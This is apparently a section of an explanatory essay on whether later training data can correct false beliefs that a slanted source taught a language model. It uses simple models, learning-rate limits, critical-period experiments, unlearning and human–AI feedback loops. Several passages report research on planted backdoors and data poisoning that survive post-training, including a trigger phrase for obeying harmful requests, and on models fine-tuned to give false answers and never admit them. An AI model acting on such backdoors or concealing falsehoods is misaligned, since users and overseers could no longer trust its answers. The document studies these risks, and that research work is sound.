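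The amount of evidence needed to correct an error in a network isn't necessarily proportional to the amount that caused it. It also depends on the learning rate, the order and wording of the documents, and how widely the false claim has spread, so only experiments can show whether early slant is permanent.

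## Whether later evidence can undo what a slanted source taught

Suppose a dogmatic source teaches a model to believe B and then disappears, so that every later document about the question comes from an honest writer. Whether the belief is locked in depends on how many of these documents it takes to correct it.

### How quickly a confident error corrects itself

The one-number model from the previous section has a score *z*, the log odds of B. Its probability for B is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function known as the sigmoid. If a fraction *f* of the documents give B, the slope of the average log loss with respect to *z* is p − f. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so when the steps are small, the score changes at the rate

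dz/dt = f − p,

where *t* is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The score falls whenever *p* is above *f* and rises whenever it is below, so *p* approaches *f* from any starting point. In the limit, the old source leaves no trace. The correction is also largest when the model is most confidently wrong. For a model that is 99% sure of B and now reads honest documents (f = 0.2), the rate is −0.79, close to the maximum of −0.8.

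This fast correction depends on the loss function. If training minimised half the squared error instead, the rate would be (f − p) × p(1 − p). The extra factor, p(1 − p), is the slope of the sigmoid, which is nearly flat when p is close to 0 or 1. This makes the correction about a hundred times smaller at 99% and a million times smaller at 99.9999%. Log loss avoids the problem because its penalty rises steeply enough near certainty to cancel the sigmoid's flatness.

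The table shows roughly how many honest documents it takes, on average, to bring a learner back to 50%. Both gradient learners have a learning rate of 0.1.

| Learner | Starts 99% sure of B | Starts 99.9999% sure of B |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayesian | 6 | 17 |
| Gradient descent on log loss | 75 | 190 |
| Gradient descent on squared error | 1,500 | 12.5 million |

If a Bayesian gave A a prior probability of zero, no evidence could raise it, but the naive Bayesian in the running example recovers easily. After 1,000 reports, 40% of them from the dogmatic source, its log odds for B average 55.5. Each honest report lowers them by 0.6 ln 4 ≈ 0.83 on average, so about 67 honest reports bring it back to even odds. It needs so few because most of the 1,000 reports cancelled each other out, leaving B ahead by only 40 reports on average.

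### What could make an error last

If log loss corrects errors this quickly, a lasting error must have another cause. The slanted source may still be in the training data. If the developer trains a new model on the 1,000 contaminated reports plus new honest ones, it takes 67 new reports to bring A and B to a tie and 5,400 to lower B's probability to 25%. Deleting the source's 400 reports lowers it to 20% without any new reports.

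The learning rate may also have fallen too far for later documents to correct the error. Each document can lower the score by at most the learning rate, so the total possible correction is the sum of the remaining rates. A model that is 99% sure of B has a score of 4.6. If the remaining rates add up to 2, even an endless series of documents supporting A leaves it at least 93% sure. The same limit applies when a model sees each document only once and only a few of them correct the error. If no later document discusses the question, there is nothing to change the score.

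These obstacles slow the correction or stop it early, but learned distrust could change the limit itself. Suppose the dogmatic source has a share of only 10%, but the model has learned to take only a tenth as much from each honest document. The limit for B is then

(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) = 62%,

compared with 28% if the model learned equally from both. This would be true lock-in, because more documents in the same proportions wouldn't help. Nobody has measured a discount nearly this large, however, and the learned preferences that researchers have found were small or easy to reverse.

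Real networks also have many layers, and the features that early layers learn can affect everything the model learns later. Researchers have studied this possibility mostly in image recognition.

### Networks that didn't recover from a bad start

*Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compared networks to animals that have cataracts early in life. The networks trained first on blurred images and then on clear ones. If the blur lasted too long, their final accuracy was lower regardless of how much training on clear images followed. A temporary blur after the early phase of training had little effect.

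Early data can hold a network back even when it isn't missing information the way blurred images are. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on half of an image dataset and then on all of it. On new images, an 18-layer network trained this way scored 51.7%, compared with 56.2% for one that had the full dataset from the start. With a different training algorithm, the scores were 74.4% and 78.0%. Both networks fitted their training data perfectly. Even a few passes through the first half were enough to lower accuracy on new images.

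The damage appears only in networks with several layers. Logistic regression lost less than one percentage point in the same comparison. This fits the calculation above, because logistic regression extends the one-number model to many inputs and its loss has a single lowest point.

Some settings let the deeper networks catch up, but their final weights then had little in common with those from the first half, and training took about as long as starting again. Ash and Adams had more success by shrinking all the weights towards zero and adding a little random noise before training on new data. Shrinking makes the network less confident but mostly preserves which answer it prefers.

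Later work suggests that the learning rate explains much of the apparent permanence. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated both experiments with a learning rate that fell by 3% on every pass through the data. At that rate of decay, even endless training amounts to only about 33 passes at the starting rate. After 140 passes the rate is 1.4% of its initial value, so a network that first sees clear images then can change little. When Pawlak reset the rate to its initial value, the loss from starting on part of the data vanished and the loss from blurred images became much smaller.

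The schedule probably isn't the whole explanation. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, and attributes them to the network's depth and the structure of the data. Pawlak also found that resetting the learning rate helped less when only some categories of image had been corrupted. Those networks kept confusing the affected categories with similar ones, even when their overall accuracy was high. A source slanted on one subject is more like corrupting some categories than blurring every image.

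These experiments are weak evidence about beliefs, because none of them taught a network anything false. A blur also damages every feature at once, whereas a false claim about a war leaves most of a model's knowledge intact. The experiments do suggest that a developer who wants to correct an existing model should raise its learning rate first, although the larger updates also change what the model had right.

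### Post-training and the pull of pretraining

Post-training is the first chance to correct what a commercial model learned in pretraining. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reports that three of four planted behaviours survived post-training when the planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. One of the three was a preference for false comparisons, such as the claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

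Obeying harmful requests after a trigger phrase was the behaviour that didn't measurably survive post-training. The post-training data was general conversation, which included many safe answers to harmful requests but probably little about the lengths of rivers. This fits the one-number model, in which a belief doesn't change until the data contradicts it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the models often produced incoherent text after the trigger and may never have learned the harmful behaviour properly. In an earlier experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, behaviours planted by fine-tuning did survive safety training, but the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly did not.

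A correction made in post-training may also wear off. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are elastic, meaning they tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama models on three parts of a dataset in turn and saved a copy after each part. They then trained later copies on answers from earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers from later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers produced a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the two losses were sometimes as close as 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two directions used different answers as targets, so the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

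In a second experiment, researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on more positive reviews wrote more positive text at first, but they turned negative faster and ended up more negative than the others. A similar test with safe and unsafe answers gave the same pattern. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

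The one-number model can't behave this way, because when two copies read the same documents, the one that starts with the more positive score always stays above the other. Ji and colleagues explain the result by treating a model as a compressed version of all its data. They prove, under an assumption about how that data is distributed, that disturbing the model worsens its fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pretraining has a thousand times as much text as post-training, a small amount of new data would damage what the model learned in post-training about a thousand times as much as what it learned in pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to single examples and argues that those furthest from the model's current predictions pull it back most strongly.

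Elasticity would pull a model back toward whichever answer dominated pretraining. If pretraining taught B and post-training taught A, further fine-tuning could bring B back. If pretraining taught A, a later slanted source would have trouble making B last. It is uncertain how far this applies to facts, because the theorem describes a model trained on all the data together and the experiments tested tone and safety.

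### Correcting a false fact

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether further training could correct false facts in language models that had been trained on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Training on text that didn't mention the affected countries did not remove the false answers. After 2,048 updates, the models gave a false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on the true statements did work, and the models then preferred the right capital in 96 to 100% of comparisons.

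The correction also lasted in smaller tests with one Llama and one Gemma model. Neither returned to the false answer in 48 test questions after training on another 512,000 tokens that didn't mention the facts. This is some evidence against elasticity for facts, although the additional text, unlike the negative reviews in Ji and colleagues' experiment, didn't push the models back towards their earlier answer.

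Models that relearned the right answer couldn't always use it. Tian and Rizoiu also had the models play a game with eight cities on a board. A fixed program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether a country's capital was in a particular group of four cities, then picked the city that best fit the answers. The table shows how often the program picked the right capital when it questioned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, in runs where false statements had replaced the true ones.

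| Earlier training | After training on true statements |
|---|---|
| False capitals | 10.8% |
| True capitals | 88.4% |

Before the correction, the models trained on false capitals had scored between 81% and 94% in the same game, where guessing would give 12.5%, so the correction itself caused the drop. The program picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, which shows that the models had not kept the false answer. They answered "true" about half the time, whatever the right answer was. Somehow, training on a false statement and then on its opposite had left them unable to answer this kind of question.

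This result comes from three runs of one small model, and it was much weaker in a more realistic version where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones. There, the correction lowered the score only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Even so, the corrected models preferred the truth by a much smaller margin than models that had never learned the false capitals. They were also more likely to use the false capital in the game when told to, doing so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the others.

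A model can also lose one part of a false story and keep the rest. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people faced some kind of legal action, and 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires. As training went on, the model went from using the number 183 in 22 of 48 replies to using it in 3. But when the researchers asked whether its figure for people charged was above 50 or above 100, wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 longer answers about the fires, and eight of those 15 gave another number or none. A developer who checked only for the number 183 would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

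Corrections may also have wider side effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out that a true update looks the same to a model as a false one if it contradicts what the model has already learned. In its experiments, fine-tuning models on false outcomes of recent events made them misbehave in other ways. However, the training instructions told the models to give the false answer and never admit that it was false, which may have taught them to deceive, and ordinary corrections contain no such instructions. The degree of misbehaviour changed when the training data gave the models a coherent story to believe, so the way developers present a correction seems to matter.

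Instead of teaching the truth, developers can try to remove the false claim, which is called unlearning. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing methods tend either to hide the knowledge, so that a suitable prompt can bring it back, or to destroy much else along with it. Unlearning can also fail when the developer later stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that unlearning often changes the weights so little that the old and new values round to the same number, which makes the models before and after unlearning virtually identical.

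*OFFSIDE* (2025) tests whether unlearning a false claim first makes it easier to teach a model the correct one. For a Qwen model that handles both images and text, it made almost no difference. The model scored 9.26 for factual accuracy on the new facts without unlearning, and between 9.19 and 9.23 across five unlearning methods. Unlearning did help suppress the old claims. The model's score on these, where lower is better, was 8.36 without unlearning and 4.55 after the most effective method. Teaching the truth and removing the falsehood therefore seem to be partly separate tasks, at least with current methods.

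### When model output becomes training text

So far, the later evidence has come from people. But people now publish text that models wrote, and developers train new models on it, so the evidence a new model learns from could include an earlier model's errors.

Suppose the next corpus contains a share *m* of text by the current model, a share *d* from a dogmatic source and a share *h* from honest writers. If the model's text gives B as often as the model's own probability for B, the next model's probability is

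p_new = m p + d + 0.2h.

Repeating this for many generations leads to

p = 0.2 + 0.8 × d / (d + h).

A larger share *m* slows the change from one generation to the next but does not affect the result, which depends only on the amount of dogmatic text per honest document. If the dogmatic source disappears, the error eventually disappears too.

The outcome is different if the model always gives its most likely answer. A model that gives B a slightly higher probability than A then writes B every time, so it acts as a dogmatic source. With no other dogmatic source, B stays ahead in the next corpus if *m* is above 37.5%, the same threshold as for any other dogmatic source. Each model then passes B on to the next, even if every human writer is honest. The calculation assumes that developers don't filter out model text and that the models people use don't affect their views.

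Economists and engineers have studied similar loops among people. In the DeGroot model, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear. A stubborn agent never changes its opinion. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019) show in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* that a single stubborn agent eventually brings everyone to its view. If everyone gives its opinion a weight of 1%, the average distance from that opinion halves about every 69 rounds. Nothing pulls the others back, because they only average what they have already heard.

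This result depends on three conditions. First, the stubborn agent must reach everyone, at least indirectly, as *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) states formally. Second, all stubborn agents must hold the same view. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010) proves that when they disagree, other people's opinions keep fluctuating. Third, nobody can receive new evidence about the world. This corresponds to h = 0 in the formula above, where *p* goes to 1 however small *d* is, but a modest supply of honest new text prevents that.

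However, people who average their beliefs with others' can be misled even when they keep receiving new evidence. In *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents* (Vial and Subramanian, 2019), every ordinary agent receives a noisy but honest signal each round. Each agent keeps two running counts, one of the evidence for the truth and one of the evidence against it, and blends them with its contacts' counts. The stubborn agents, or bots, have a count of zero for the truth and a growing count against it. Each round of blending dilutes an ordinary agent's count for the truth, so that count levels off, while its count against the truth grows without limit.

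The result depends on *c*, the number of rounds multiplied by the chance that a typical contact is a bot. In a very large random network, the average agent's belief approaches

θ (1 − e^(−cη)) / (cη),

where θ is the true value and η is the weight agents give to their contacts. With θ = 0.8 and η = 0.5, the belief is 0.78 when c = 0.1, 0.63 when c = 1 and 0.16 when c = 10. Agents can therefore learn the truth early on and later forget it, although honest signals never stop arriving. They would avoid this if they learned to recognise the bots, but the model doesn't let them. A language model trained on fresh text is also less exposed, because a fixed share of honest documents holds its probability for B at a fixed level.

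A feedback loop between people and an AI system can distort beliefs even when no agent is stubborn. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds to the DeGroot model an AI system that trains on a weighted average of people's opinions. People then partly adopt its output. Opinions still converge, but possibly on a value that gives some groups' original information too much weight. Some choices of training weights reliably improve on having no AI across a range of plausible social networks, but only if the system retrains slowly enough. Using separate systems, each trained on people who know a particular topic, helps at any retraining speed. People in the model receive evidence only at the start, so the model can't show whether later evidence would correct the distortion.

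Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, do include later evidence. In their model, N − 1 users and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity, and everyone makes a new noisy measurement in each round. The AI learns from the users' beliefs with trust λ₁, and the users learn from the AI with trust λ₂. Users treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own earlier beliefs again when these come back to them. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth if

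(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ ≤ 1,

and that above this threshold they almost certainly don't. The left side is the factor by which old evidence grows each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. At 1.1, a hundred passes multiply the weight of an early measurement by about 14,000, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate and can't keep up. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough.

The condition for lock-in is harder to meet than it looks. The AI in this model adds up its users' confidence, so a hundred moderately sure people make it extremely sure. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow. Even a small error also counts as failure in the theorem. The measurements here are unbiased, so with 100 users, the belief that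 locks in would probably be close to the truth. But if the early evidence was slanted, as it would be from a dogmatic source, the belief could be far off.

They also simulated the loop with 100 agents run by GPT-4.1 Nano, each consulting an AI authority that had read all their opinions. On four contested topics from Reddit, the agents' views converged near one end of the scale. The agents never received outside evidence, and their instructions specified how much to trust the authority, so the simulation can't show whether evidence would have changed their views.

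Qiu and colleagues analysed the variety of concepts in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. On their main measure, concepts related to morality, politics and religion became less varied after each of three model updates. Over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed individual users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. They describe this evidence as preliminary and don't know what caused the drops. People can also write about fewer subjects without believing anything false about them.

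Qiu and colleagues note that their model leaves out fact-checking by users and abilities that AI systems gain from sources other than human opinion. Both would work like the honest share *h* in the calculation above. They would help most on questions that someone can check by measurement or proof, and least on obscure events that only the dogmatic source reports.
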